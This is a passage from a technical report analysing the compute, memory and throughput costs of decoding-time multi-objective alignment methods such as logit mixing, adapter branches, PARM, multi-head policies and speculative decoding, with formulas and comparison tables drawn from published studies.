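The software standardises each adapter's scores across the seven candidates. It then compares the candidates in pairs, giving less influence to scores based on uncertain predictions. These comparisons use only a few numbers per candidate and take very little compute.

Karmakar and colleagues state that the compute needed for scoring is proportional to the number of candidates times the number of adapters times the length of each step. With seven candidates, three adapters and steps of 40 tokens, the adapters process $7\times3\times40=840$ tokens per step. The formula above also uses the base model's probabilities, so the base model processes another 280. Together they process 1,120 tokens to keep 40, or 28 for each token of the response. With ten objectives, this would rise to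 77 for each token of the response.

A single user's wait could still be short, because the candidates already exist when scoring begins and the GPU can process their tokens in parallel. On a B200, scoring 1,120 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes at least 7 milliseconds, while generating 40 tokens with the same model takes at least 70 milliseconds. If the proposal model is small and fast, Swiss-Knife could respond sooner than ordinary decoding with the base model, although every word would come from the smaller model. A server already at its arithmetic limit, however, would have to do 28 times the work per token.

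Karmakar and colleagues also report that changing the objectives requires no training and takes 0.05 milliseconds, which is the time needed to change the weights or swap an adapter. Generating and scoring the seven candidates at every step of every response takes as much computation after the change as before.

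## Memory and the number of requests served at once

Running several models or adapters for each response takes up GPU memory, which limits how many requests a server can handle at once. All requests share one copy of a model's weights, but each request normally needs a separate KV cache for every model that processes the request.

*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100 with 40 GB of memory. The weights fill about 65% of the memory and the caches close to 30%. Since the weights have a fixed size and temporary data needs little space, the caches determine how many requests fit.

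With 16-bit numbers, the cache for a request of $n$ tokens takes up

$$C=2\cdot L\cdot h_{kv}\cdot d_{\text{head}}\cdot n\cdot 2 \text{ bytes},$$

as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. The model has $L$ layers with $h_{kv}$ key-value heads each, and every head stores $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers. The first 2 stands for the key and the value, the last for the two bytes per number. If a GPU has $M$ bytes of memory, the weights of all the models take up $W$ bytes, and each request needs $q$ separate caches, the largest possible number of requests is

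$$B_{\max}=\left\lfloor\frac{M-W}{q\,C}\right\rfloor.$$

Full copies of a model increase both $W$ and $q$. Adapters barely change $W$, but in logit mixing they usually increase $q$ as much as full copies do.

### Why adapters need separate caches

Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, explain how an adapter affects the cache. If $X$ is the input to an attention layer, the adapted model stores

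$$K=X(W^K+\Delta^K),\qquad V=X(W^V+\Delta^V),$$

where $W^K$ and $W^V$ belong to the base model and $\Delta^K$ and $\Delta^V$ are the adapter's low-rank changes. An adapter on the key or value matrices therefore changes the stored numbers directly. An adapter on the query matrix alone leaves that layer's cache as it was, but it changes the layer's output. The next layer then computes its keys and values from a different $X$, and so does every layer after it.

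Two adapters that share all the weights of the base model can still need separate caches for the same text. Changes so late in the network that no keys or values depend on them, such as extra output heads, don't require separate caches. The memory bound that Karmakar and colleagues give for Swiss-Knife includes the base model and the adapters but not the caches.

### Requests on an 80 GB GPU

The following request counts are for a GPU with 80 GB of memory and requests of 4,096 tokens, including the response. A model with the dimensions of LLaMA 2 7B needs 0.52 MB of cache per token, or 2.15 GB per request. One merged policy takes up 14 GB and leaves 66 GB for caches, enough for 30 requests. Three adapter branches need 6.4 GB of cache per request, so only 10 requests fit. Three full models leave 38 GB for caches, enough for five requests. These counts leave out working memory, which would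 lower all of them, and the adapters, which take up about 0.2 GB.

Most newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key-value head. Llama 3 8B has eight key-value heads per layer, while LLaMA 2 7B has 32. *ForkKV* (Wang, Ren and Gui, 2026) reports that a context of 32,000 tokens takes up 4 GB in Llama 3 8B. This is about 0.13 MB per token, or 0.54 GB for a request of 4,096 tokens. The next table compares the two models. Its last two rows cover reward-guided decoding, using the model counts that Lin and colleagues give for PARM and GenARM and assuming that each reward model is a full model the same size as the base model.

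| Arrangement | Caches per request | Requests, LLaMA 2 7B | Requests, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged policy | 1 | 30 | 119 |
| Three adapter branches | 3 | 10 | 39 |
| Three full models | 3 | 5 | 19 |
| Base model and one reward model (PARM) | 2 | 12 | 44 |
| Base model and three reward models (GenARM) | 4 | 2 | 7 |

With the smaller cache, about four times as many requests fit in every arrangement, but the ratios between the arrangements hardly change. Three adapter branches still serve a third as many requests as a merged policy, because the cache size cancels out. The ratio for three full models is slightly worse than before because the newer model's weights are larger. If the reward models are adapters on the older base model, PARM can serve 15 requests at once and GenARM can serve seven.

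A larger GPU reduces the disadvantage of full models, because their weights take up a smaller share of its memory. On a B200 with 180 GB, the older model could serve 77 requests at once as a merged policy, 25 as three adapter branches and 21 as three full models. If each full model instead has its own 80 GB GPU, the three GPUs can serve 30 requests at once, or ten per GPU, which is twice as many as when every GPU holds all three models.

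Caches can still be large with grouped-query attention. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model that uses it, *PipeMax* (2026) puts the cache for 512 requests of 1,024 tokens each at about 133 GB. Three adapter branches would need about 400 GB.

### Throughput on a full GPU

A server that processes fewer requests in each batch generates fewer tokens each time it reads the weights. The following table applies the minimum step time from the section on merged policies to an H100, which has 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes per second. It gives the time per token for a single request of 4,096 tokens and the total throughput when the GPU holds as many requests as possible.

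| Model | Arrangement | Time per token, one request | Requests on a full GPU | Tokens per second, full GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | Merged policy | 4.9 ms | 30 | 1,260 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Three adapter branches | 6.2 ms | 10 | 420 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Three full models | 14.7 ms | 5 | 220 |
| Llama 3 8B | Merged policy | 5.0 ms | 119 | 4,920 |
| Llama 3 8B | Three adapter branches | 5.3 ms | 39 | 1,630 |
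| Llama 3 8B | Three full models | 15.0 ms | 19 | 800 |

In a test with one request, adapter branches would take 27% longer than a merged policy on the older model, but only 7% longer on the newer one. On a full GPU, they reduce throughput by two thirds for both models. Grouped-query attention therefore makes a single-request test even less informative about how much throughput a busy service would lose.

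Latency per token can look acceptable even under full load. A full H100 reads almost all of its memory once per step, whether it holds one cache per request or three. Each step therefore takes 22 to 24 milliseconds in every row, and each running request receives more than 40 tokens per second. However, more requests have to wait when each needs three caches. *Improving the Serving Performance of Multi-LoRA Large Language Models* (2025) describes requests queueing for GPU memory, which delays their first token.

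The smaller batch explains only part of the lost throughput. If the operator limited the older merged policy to ten requests at once, it would generate 930 tokens per second. The drop from 930 to 420 comes from reading three caches for each response. An operator whose server never has more than ten such requests at once could serve them all at once with adapter branches, although each step would take longer.

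Measurements show that throughput depends strongly on batch size. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that raising the batch size from 1 to 32 lengthened a decoding step from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts and from 17 to 34 for longer ones, so throughput rose 27-fold and 16-fold. The gain is smaller for longer texts because their caches take longer to read. For long texts, *HiKV* (2026) attributes about 20% of Llama 3 8B's memory traffic to the cache when the model serves one request and over 90% when it serves 64 at once.

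Throughput gains shrink before the memory is full. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) reports that OPT-1.3B, a small older model, came close to its maximum throughput with 40% of the cache memory, and OPT-2.7B with 50%. On such a server, additional weights could occupy memory that would otherwise add little throughput. Logit mixing would still run several sequences for each response, so its throughput would remain well below that of a merged policy.

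Keeping caches in the server's main memory does not easily solve the problem of limited GPU memory, because transferring them is slow. *DualDecoder* (2026) gives a speed of 64 GB per second for the connection between GPU and CPU. At that speed, moving one 2.15 GB cache takes 34 milliseconds, longer than a complete decoding step for 30 requests on the H100.

### Serving many adapters from one base model

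Serving software has reduced wasted memory and made it possible to batch requests that use different adapters. Earlier systems reserved one continuous stretch of memory per request, large enough for the longest possible response. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, only 20% to 38% of the cache memory in these systems held tokens. Their system, vLLM, divides the cache into small blocks and allocates each block when a request needs it. This raised throughput two- to fourfold at the same latency.

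Paging also lets several continuations from the same model share one cached copy of the text they have in common, which suits the blockwise decoding described in the previous section. With 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each, the 15 discarded blocks add at most 240 tokens to the cache, or about 6% for a request of 4,096 tokens. The scorer needs its own cache. Adapter branches cannot share cached text in this way.

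The next advance was to serve requests for different adapters in one batch. Punica runs the base model's calculations for all requests together and applies each request's adapter with a specialised GPU operation. A batch with different adapters ran almost as fast as a batch that shared one adapter. Chen, Ye and colleagues report 12 times the throughput of existing systems, with two milliseconds of added latency per token.

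*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) also puts adapters and caches in a single pool of pages. Each page holds one vector as wide as the model's hidden layer, so a tensor of keys or values for 100 tokens takes 100 pages and an adapter matrix of rank 8 takes 8. The server keeps all adapters in main memory and loads only those that the current batch uses. On an 80 GB A100 with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, S-LoRA completed 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Running five merged copies of the model with vLLM gave 2.04 requests per second, because the copies left little room for caches and could not share a batch.

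Sheng and colleagues also tested merging one adapter at a time into the base model. Merging was faster with a single adapter, but throughput fell with more than two because the GPU was partly idle while the server switched adapters.

This design is now standard. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes recent systems that batch the base computation across adapters and keep the adapters in GPU memory beside the weights and caches. Researchers have since worked on dividing that memory between adapters and caches, loading adapters faster and writing better GPU code for them. These improvements have not removed the underlying limit. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) found that vLLM's throughput levelled off at large batch sizes, especially for long texts, despite paging.

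Most of this work assumes that each request uses one adapter. Logit mixing can use the same batching for the adapter branches of a single request. Storing thousands of adapters matters less here, since a service with three objectives needs only three.

The number of caches stays the same. vLLM includes the adapter's identity in the label of each cache block (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*). By default, it therefore never reuses a block that another adapter has computed, even for the same prompt.

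Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this separation on a service in which several agents with different adapters read the same 32,000-token context. When they increased the number of simultaneous workflows from one to eight, each with its own adapters, throughput fell by about 90%. The separate caches filled the memory, and the server had to process the same text again for each adapter.

### Reusing the base model's cache

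Activated LoRA avoids separate caches for the prompt by applying each adapter only from a short activation sequence onwards. The model processes all earlier tokens with the base weights, so any number of such adapters can share the base model's keys and values for those tokens. After activation, the model stores separate keys and values for each adapter.

Several adapters can share the prompt's cache within one request. Greenewald and colleagues describe this as the case with the greatest advantage over ordinary LoRA. They have in mind adapters that separately check a finished answer, but logit mixing could activate all its adapters at the start of the response. With $k$ adapters, a prompt of $P$ tokens and a response of $R$ tokens, the caches would then cover $P+kR$ tokens instead of $k(P+R)$. For three adapters and the median lengths in the Azure conversation trace (928 prompt tokens and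 41 response tokens), this is 1,051 tokens instead of 2,907. A merged policy would need 969.

The saving shrinks as responses grow. If the 4,096 tokens in the LLaMA 2 example are a 3,600-token prompt and a 496-token response, the caches take up 2.67 GB per request, and 24 requests fit instead of ten. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 3,096-token response, only 12 fit. In a longer conversation, the server could process each finished response once with the base model and discard the adapters' copies, keeping separate caches only for the response in progress.

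Even if the prompt's cache is stored only once, the GPU may read it separately for each branch at every step. In that case, 24 requests with 3,600-token prompts require 169 GB of memory traffic per step on the H100, and throughput is about 470 tokens per second, only slightly better than the 420 of ordinary branches. Most of the gain depends on attention software that reads each part of the cache once for all three branches, which raises throughput to about 1,000 tokens per second.

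The published speedups are much larger because they were measured on short outputs, often after long prompts. Li and colleagues report up to 58 times lower latency than with ordinary adapters when generating 16 tokens. With ordinary adapters, most of that time goes into reprocessing the prompt, which Activated LoRA avoids. Logit mixing runs its adapters for the whole response, so a 300-token response would speed up far less.

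Operators would also have to train activated adapters instead of ordinary ones. Across seven benchmark tasks and four models, Greenewald and colleagues found no consistent difference in accuracy between the two kinds, but individual results varied widely. On a task that involved altering Hindi sentences, Llama 3.1 8B reached 86% accuracy with the ordinary adapter and 35% with the activated one. Greenewald and colleagues trained the adapters on example answers and did not try reinforcement learning, which is the usual way to produce the specialised policies for logit mixing.

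Ordinary adapters can also use the base model's cache, but the result is only approximate. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tested this with two adapters on Qwen3-1.7B, one for answering questions from documents and one for arithmetic. The base model processed all but the last token of the prompt, and the adapter processed that token and generated the response. With 8,000-token prompts, the first token arrived after 30 milliseconds instead of 486, not counting the 417 milliseconds the base model needed once to fill the cache. For three adapters run in turn, the total time to first token, including filling the cache, would be about 0.5 seconds instead of 1.5.

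The shortcut reduced accuracy in most of Rajput's tests. It fell from 54.4% to 49.8% on arithmetic problems, though an adapter trained with a different random seed lost only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Peak memory was only 12% lower with two adapters and an 8,000-token prompt, because the software copied the shared cache for each adapter as soon as generation began. Paged storage could avoid the copies, but Rajput did not implement it.

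A more careful approximation shares only part of the cache. In ForkKV, the server stores the base model's projection $xW$ once for all adapters, together with a small vector $xA_i$ for each adapter. Multiplying this vector by the adapter's second matrix $B_i$ recovers the adapter's own contribution. For $k$ adapters of rank $r$ and keys or values of width $d$, the memory relative to separate caches is

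$$\frac{1}{k}+\frac{r}{d}.$$

For three rank-16 adapters on Llama 3 8B, where $d$ is 1,024, this is 35%. The 80 GB GPU would hold 113 requests instead of 39, almost as many as with a merged policy.

The formula for recovering the keys and values is exact only in the first layer, because the inputs $x$ differ between adapters in later layers. On a tool-calling benchmark, Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of 1.6% with this method and 21% when the adapters shared the whole cache. Across their workloads, the method's throughput was 1.25 to 3 times that of existing multi-adapter systems.

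*LRAgent* (Jeon, Ha and Kim, 2026) tested the same idea with three adapters that took turns as planner, tool user and reviewer. The first version shares the base part of the cache but still runs every adapter over the whole text. The second version requires all adapters to have the same first matrix $A$, so they can share the small vectors as well, and none has to reprocess text that another has already read. The table shows the results for LLaMA 3.1 8B on a 48 GB A6000. Throughput includes the tokens that the model reads, and accuracy is the average on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark.

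| Cache | Throughput, 1,900 tokens | Throughput, 33,700 tokens | Throughput, 66,400 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each adapter | 176 | 683 | out of memory | 38.9% |
| Shared base part | 169 | 970 | 823 | 38.6% |
| Shared base part and shared vectors | 189 | 1,678 | 1,791 | 37.9% |
| Fully shared | 194 | 1,698 | 1,827 | 36.4% |

Both versions reduced cache memory to about a third. For short texts, sharing the base part alone was slightly slower than keeping separate caches, so the benefit depends on context length.

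In logit mixing, the adapters would share the prompt but still have to run at every new token, so the second version would save prompt processing and memory but not the repeated decoding passes. Sharing a cache could also reduce quality in a way these benchmarks do not measure, because it makes the adapters' internal states more alike, while logit mixing relies on the differences between their predictions. An adapter could answer most questions correctly but shift the probability of a harmful token less than it did with its own cache, which would change the balance between objectives that a given set of preference weights produces.

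## How far the overhead can be reduced

Sharing KV caches saves memory, but every model still has to run. Other methods reduce the number of forward passes. One reward model can replace several, different objectives can share all but the last layer of a policy, and a small model can draft tokens so that larger models run less often. Developers can also train one policy to imitate the guided policy, which removes the overhead. Most of these methods make it harder to add an objective later.

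### One reward model for all objectives

With GenARM, each new objective adds a forward pass to every token. PARM, the method of Lin and colleagues, avoids this with a single reward model whose adapter depends on the preference weights. Each adapted matrix becomes

$$\theta(w)=\theta_0+s\big(B_1W_1A_1+B_2W_2(w)A_2\big),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original matrix and $s$ a scaling constant. The product $B_1W_1A_1$ is the same for every user. A small linear layer computes $W_2(w)$ from the preference weights. Since the layer is linear, its output is a weighted sum,

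$$W_2(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_iM_i,$$

with one small learned matrix $M_i$ per objective. PARM therefore merges parameters much as Rewarded Soups does, except that it merges tiny parts of a reward model and trains them together.

Each training step draws random preference weights, builds the matching reward model, and sums the objectives' losses using the same weights. The reward model therefore trains on mixtures of objectives, while GenARM's reward models train on one objective each. The adapter is also small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and three objectives, it has about 65,600 trainable parameters, compared with 197,000 for three separate adapters of rank 8.

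Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, argue that PARM's objective-specific part can become entangled with the shared part, because both extract features from the text. Their reward model extracts only shared features and then adjusts them to the user's preferences. It starts from a written description of each objective, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing." The model's embedding layer turns the descriptions into vectors, and the software averages these in proportion to the preference weights. Low-rank matrices then convert the average into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\eta$ for each output of the adapted layer:

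$$\tilde h=(1+\gamma)\odot(W_0+B_1W_1A_1)h+\eta.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each feature has its own multiplier. A shared feature of 2.0 with a scale of 0.1 and a shift of −0.3 becomes $1.1\times2.0-0.3=1.9$.

The server can fold $B_1W_1A_1$ into the original matrix once for all users. It can also fold in the scale, by multiplying each row of the matrix by one number, and add the shift to the layer's bias. The reward model then needs no extra operations, but it works for only one set of preference weights, so requests with different weights can't share a batch. Merged policies have the same problem. A busy server should therefore fold in only the shared part and apply the scales and shifts separately. For the query, key and value matrices of a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, the scales and shifts take up about 1.6 MB per set of preference weights. PARM needs only about 3 KB per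 set, but the server has to do PARM's low-rank multiplications for every token.

Both methods leave the base model frozen, so its KV cache stays valid when a user changes the objective weights during a conversation, and only the reward model has to reread the text. For 1,000 tokens, this takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic on a B200 with a reward model of 1.1 billion parameters, compared with about 6 milliseconds for a merged policy of 7 billion parameters.

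Adding an objective is harder with PARM and UniARM, which have to retrain their shared model on all the objectives, than with GenARM, which needs one more reward model. UniARM also needs every training response to be scored on every objective, because it uses those scores to calculate an overall label for each pair of responses.

### Does one reward model make inference $k$ times faster?

Lin and colleagues state that using a single reward model makes inference $k$ times faster than GenARM. That can be true only of the time spent on reward models, because the base model still runs for every token. If the time is proportional to the number of parameters read, the speed-up is

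$$S=\frac{N_b+kN_g}{N_b+N_g},$$

where the base model has $N_b$ parameters and each reward model $N_g$. This is always less than $k$. Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues each timed GenARM and PARM with three objectives:

| Base model | Reward models | GPU and response length | GenARM | PARM | Predicted speed-up | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.1 billion | A40, 512 tokens | 48.39 s | 38.96 s | 1.27 | 1.24 |
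| 13 billion | 7 billion | A800, 128 tokens | 18.61 s | 8.69 s | 1.70 | 2.14 |

UniARM also took 8.69 seconds in the A800 test, so its more elaborate adapter did not slow generation.

The A40 result agrees well with the formula. Running two fewer reward models saved 9.4 seconds, or 4.7 seconds each. Subtracting the reward model time leaves about 34 seconds for the base model. By this estimate, PARM adds 14% to the base model's time, close to the 16% predicted from the parameter counts. PARM cannot save much here because the reward models are small and add little overhead. With a 65-billion-parameter base model, 7-billion-parameter reward models and two objectives, the predicted speed-up is only 1.10.

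Lin and colleagues also timed the small-to-large version of MOD, which took 58.98 seconds, 10.6 seconds more than GenARM. The formula for this version includes a pass through a small untuned model. If that pass took 4.7 seconds, it would account for less than half of the difference.

In the A800 test, PARM was faster than the formula predicts. Repeating the subtraction gives 5.0 seconds for each 7-billion-parameter reward model but only 3.7 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter base model, which is implausible if time depends on size. A fixed software overhead for each model call is more likely, although neither group tested this. GenARM makes four calls per token and PARM makes two, so PARM would be 2.0 times as fast if every call took the same time. The measured times are equivalent to 36 milliseconds per call for GenARM and 34 for PARM, while an A800 can read 13 billion parameters in about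 13 milliseconds.

Xie and colleagues generated text with the software library from *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023). That paper measured 25 milliseconds per token with one model call, 48 with two and 97 with four. All the calls went to a 13-billion-parameter model, so the measurements show that time grows with the number of calls but don't show whether model size matters. PARM's advantage in the A800 test would probably be closer to 1.7 on a well-tuned server, where fixed overhead is smaller.

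### Several output heads on one backbone

A policy can also represent several objectives without running several models. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, train one model with a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. They call the training method MAH-DPO and the wider framework MAHALO. The shared layers, or backbone, compute one hidden vector $h$ per token. Each head multiplies it by its own matrix $W_i$ to get logits, which the software mixes:

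$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,W_i^{\top}h.$$

This is logit mixing with a single pass through the backbone. Each request also needs only one KV cache.

Shen and colleagues compared a two-head version of Qwen2.5-7B with an ordinary DPO policy, handling one request at a time on H100 GPUs. The average response took 13% longer with two heads, 10.46 seconds instead of 9.26, but generation speed was almost the same, at 66.7 tokens per second instead of 67.0. Multiplying time by speed gives about 698 tokens per response for the two-head model and 620 for the ordinary policy, so almost all of the extra latency probably comes from longer responses. Memory use rose by 7%, from 14.57 to 15.61 GB. This increase is about the size of one additional head, which has 545 million parameters.

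When the weights are fixed, the server can avoid even this small overhead by averaging the heads into one before generation starts, which gives exactly the same logits. Running all the heads is useful when requests with different weights share a batch. With ten objectives, the nine extra heads would take up nearly 10 GB, about two thirds as much as the original model.

The limitation is that the heads differ little. Shen and colleagues scored responses to maths problems from 0 to 1 for accuracy and for how engaging the explanation was. Training raised engagement from 0.50 to 0.87 with the accuracy head and to 0.88 with the engagement head. Accuracy after training was 0.735 with the accuracy head and 0.727 with the engagement head. Moving all the weight from one head to the other changed each score by less than 0.02. Most of the improvement came from the backbone, which is the same for every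 user.

The range was also narrow on questions where helpfulness and honesty conflicted. Switching from the helpfulness head to the honesty head lowered helpfulness from 0.620 to 0.605 and raised honesty from 0.350 to 0.360. Shen and colleagues describe this kind of control as smooth, with little interference between objectives. A service whose users want anything from a full answer to a refusal would need much larger changes. It would also have to train all the objectives on one backbone, whereas ordinary logit mixing can combine models that different groups trained separately.

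### Keeping the cache between steps

Decoders that choose between candidate steps often reprocess the selected text from the beginning as a new prompt before generating the next step. MAHALO avoids this by copying the KV cache for each candidate, scoring the candidates with a reward model, and continuing from the cache of the highest-scoring one.

With five candidates per step on 50 maths problems, carrying the cache forward reduced the latency of guided decoding from 165.4 to 39.1 seconds, a 4.2-fold speedup. Random sampling sped up 4.9-fold, from 47.6 to 9.7 seconds. Carrying the cache forward involves no approximation. It also avoids converting text back into tokens, which can split the text differently, for example around spaces, and change the next-token probabilities. The server needs some extra memory for the candidates' caches.

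Other systems will probably gain less. Suppose a problem has 200 tokens and its solution has 600, in 15 steps. Reprocessing all the earlier text for five candidates at every step involves about 36,000 tokens, which takes a 7-billion-parameter model roughly half a second of arithmetic on an H100. Most of the time saved must therefore have come from removing other inefficiencies in the slower version. Serving software such as vLLM can already reuse the cache for text that several continuations share.

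Guided decoding still took four times as long as random sampling after the change. Scoring the candidates probably took most of the additional 29 seconds. If the reward model reprocesses the text for every candidate, giving it its own cache could shorten this time too.

### Drafting tokens for several models

In *speculative decoding*, a fast model drafts several tokens and a slower model checks them all in one forward pass. For a single request, checking six tokens takes about as long as generating one, because the GPU spends most of the time reading parameters. If $q$ is the fast model's probability for a token and $p$ is the slower model's, the software accepts the token with probability $\min(1,p/q)$. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the normalised positive part of $p-q$. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as text from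 the slower model alone.

A merged policy can also use speculative decoding. In *Learning to Draft*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train small networks to decide how many tokens to draft and how many to check, and report speed-ups of 2.24 to 4.32 times on five ordinary language models. A fair comparison would therefore accelerate both the mixture and the merged policy.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Ensemble*, extend the method to mixtures by replacing $p$ with the mixed probability. One of the specialised models can then act as the drafter. On average, the software accepts a proportion

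$$a=\sum_s\min\{q(s),\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(s)\}$$

of the drafted tokens. In the hunting example from the section on logit mixing, suppose the helpful model is the drafter. It gives "Sure", "Check" and "Sorry" probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, while the equally weighted mixture gives them 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The acceptance rate is $0.25+0.35+0.05=0.65$. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the mixture is closer to the helpful model and the rate rises to 0.86.

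Fu and colleagues also let the models take turns. When one model checks a draft, it also computes probabilities for the token after it, so it can propose that token for the other model to check. For two models of equal size that each propose one token at a time, the expected speed-up over ordinary mixing is

$$S=\frac{2}{2-a}.$$

An acceptance rate of 0.65 gives a speed-up of 1.48, and a rate of 0.86 gives 1.75. The maximum speed-up with two models is 2, which makes mixing them as fast as running one. With three models, each token that one model proposes passes through the other two before being accepted or rejected, and the maximum is 3.

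Dekoninck and colleagues had earlier used speculation to mix the outputs of one 13-billion-parameter model under different instructions. Their method runs some branches less often than others and checks several tokens each time it runs them. In their tests, a simple table of likely next tokens also supplied drafts. The following table compares the two studies. For Fu and colleagues, the last column assumes that ordinary mixing of two or three models takes two or three times as long as running one.

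| Mixture | Study | Speed-up over ordinary mixing | Time relative to one model without speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | Fu and colleagues | 1.34 to 1.62 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Three models | Fu and colleagues | 1.27 to 1.85 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Two prompts, one model | Dekoninck and colleagues | 1.5 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Four prompts, one model | Dekoninck and colleagues | 2.1 to 2.2 | 1.7 to 1.9 |

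Speculation can thus remove half or more of the overhead of mixing two models. With four prompts, it reduced the number of model calls per token from 4 to between 1.32 and 1.44, but each token still took at least 74% longer than with a single prompt. These results do not support the claim by Dekoninck and colleagues that mixing adds only a marginal overhead. The time fell less than the number of calls, perhaps because each call checks several tokens and the software has more to coordinate.

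The speed-up depends on how often the models agree. Fu and colleagues found the largest speed-up for code, where syntax leaves few choices, and a smaller one for summaries. Dekoninck and colleagues found that stronger steering requires more model calls because it moves the mixture further from the drafter. Two users of the same service could therefore have different waits if they chose different weights.

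Fu and colleagues averaged probabilities in these tests, while MOD averages logits. When probabilities are averaged, the acceptance rate is at least the drafter's weight, which is 0.5 for two equally weighted models. MOD has no such guarantee. Suppose one model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 0.02 and 0.98. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities accepts 51% of the drafted tokens, while MOD accepts only 2% because it puts all its probability on the middle token. Even then, if the models take turns drafting one token at a time, decoding needs no more model calls than ordinary mixing. The speed-up for MOD should be high where the specialised models agree and low where one would answer and the other refuse.

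These methods also require all the models to share a tokenizer, as MOD does. *When to Ensemble* (2025) extends speculative decoding to models with different tokenizers by changing the rule for accepting drafted tokens.

### Drafting for reward-guided decoding

With a reward-guided method, a small aligned model can draft tokens for a large unaligned one. Ordinary speculative decoding works poorly for this because it reproduces the large model's distribution and so rejects most of the draft tokens that alignment has changed. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* that aligning the drafter for OPT-6.7B reduced the acceptance rate from 33% to 8%.

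They therefore change the acceptance rule. An aligned small model drafts each token, and the software accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{\pi_L(y_t)}{\pi_S(y_t)}\right),$$

where $\pi_L$ is the large model and $\pi_S$ the small model before preference training. The rule no longer penalises a token for being more likely after alignment. It aims at the same distribution as small-to-large logit mixing with one objective: the large model's probability multiplied by the change that training made to the small one. The separate reward model disappears, although the software still has to run the earlier version of the small model to compute $\pi_S$.

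Li, Wu and colleagues prove that the method reproduces the optimal aligned policy if the drafter is perfectly aligned, a condition they acknowledge is hard to verify. The proof also assumes that the products of probabilities sum to one without rescaling, which they generally don't. Suppose the small model gives two tokens probabilities of 50% each before training and 80% and 20% afterwards, while the large model gives them 90% and 10%. The correct probability for the second token is 2.7%, but the method generates it 4% of the time.

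They measured the time per response, up to 128 tokens, on an L40S GPU:

| Large model | Unguided | With the aligned drafter | Best-of-$n$ | Drafter relative to unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5 s | 10.7 s | 58.0 s ($n=10$) | 1.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 5.5 s | 7.8 s | 22.7 s ($n=5$) | 1.4 |
| OPT-13B | 9.5 s | 13.6 s | 69.4 s ($n=5$) | 1.4 |

The method is 2.9 to 5.4 times as fast as best-of-$n$, but the call counts show that best-of-$n$ generated its candidates separately. Batching them would probably have brought its time much closer to that of the unguided model. Generation with the drafter is at least 40% slower than with the unguided model. With the OPT models, the large model still ran about 113 times for 128 tokens, so drafting saved few passes.

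The reward scores are also uncertain, since they come from single runs. Ordinary speculative decoding should leave the average reward unchanged, but the average fell from 3.21 to 2.00 for OPT-6.7B and rose from 3.13 to 3.85 for OPT-13B. These changes are about as large as the gains reported for the aligned drafter. Each test also used only one reward. With several objectives, the drafter would have to be a conditioned policy or a mixture of small models.

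Other methods draft whole steps of a solution. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) has a small model write each step and uses the step's reward to decide whether to keep it or have the large model write another. The output follows a blend of the two models' distributions, so the method is inexact even with a perfect reward.

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, correct for the difference between the models. The small model $\pi_S$ drafts $n$ versions of the next step, and each version $y$ receives an adjusted reward

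$$\tilde r(y)=r(y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_B(y)}{\pi_S(y)}.$$

The correction raises the score of steps that the large model $\pi_B$ would generate more often than the small one. The algorithm then picks a step with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\tilde r}$, where $\tilde r$ is the adjusted reward. If that step's adjusted reward is below a threshold, the large model generates $n$ new versions. Otherwise the large model only has to compute the probabilities of the drafts, which it can do in parallel.

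With a 1.7-billion-parameter drafter and a 14-billion-parameter base model, the method accepted about 90% of the drafter's steps. With four candidates, it took about 15 seconds per problem, 28% less than the 21 seconds needed when the base model wrote every candidate. With 16 candidates, it took 33 seconds instead of 45. The reduction was smaller, 17% to 22%, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each test used three GPUs, one each for the drafter, the base model and the reward model. The reward model accounted for a substantial part of the time. Uncorrected reward-guided speculation was faster, but it accepted 95% to 98% of the drafter's steps and solved only about as many problems as the drafter did with best-of-$n$ selection.

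Geuter and colleagues prove that their distribution approaches the ideal one as $n$ grows, but the guarantee is of little practical use. With their settings, a guidance strength of $\lambda=20$ and rewards of up to 1, it ensures a KL divergence below 1 only with more than $10^{17}$ candidates per step. The method may well do better than this bound, but only experiments can show how closely it approximates the ideal distribution with 4 or 16 candidates.

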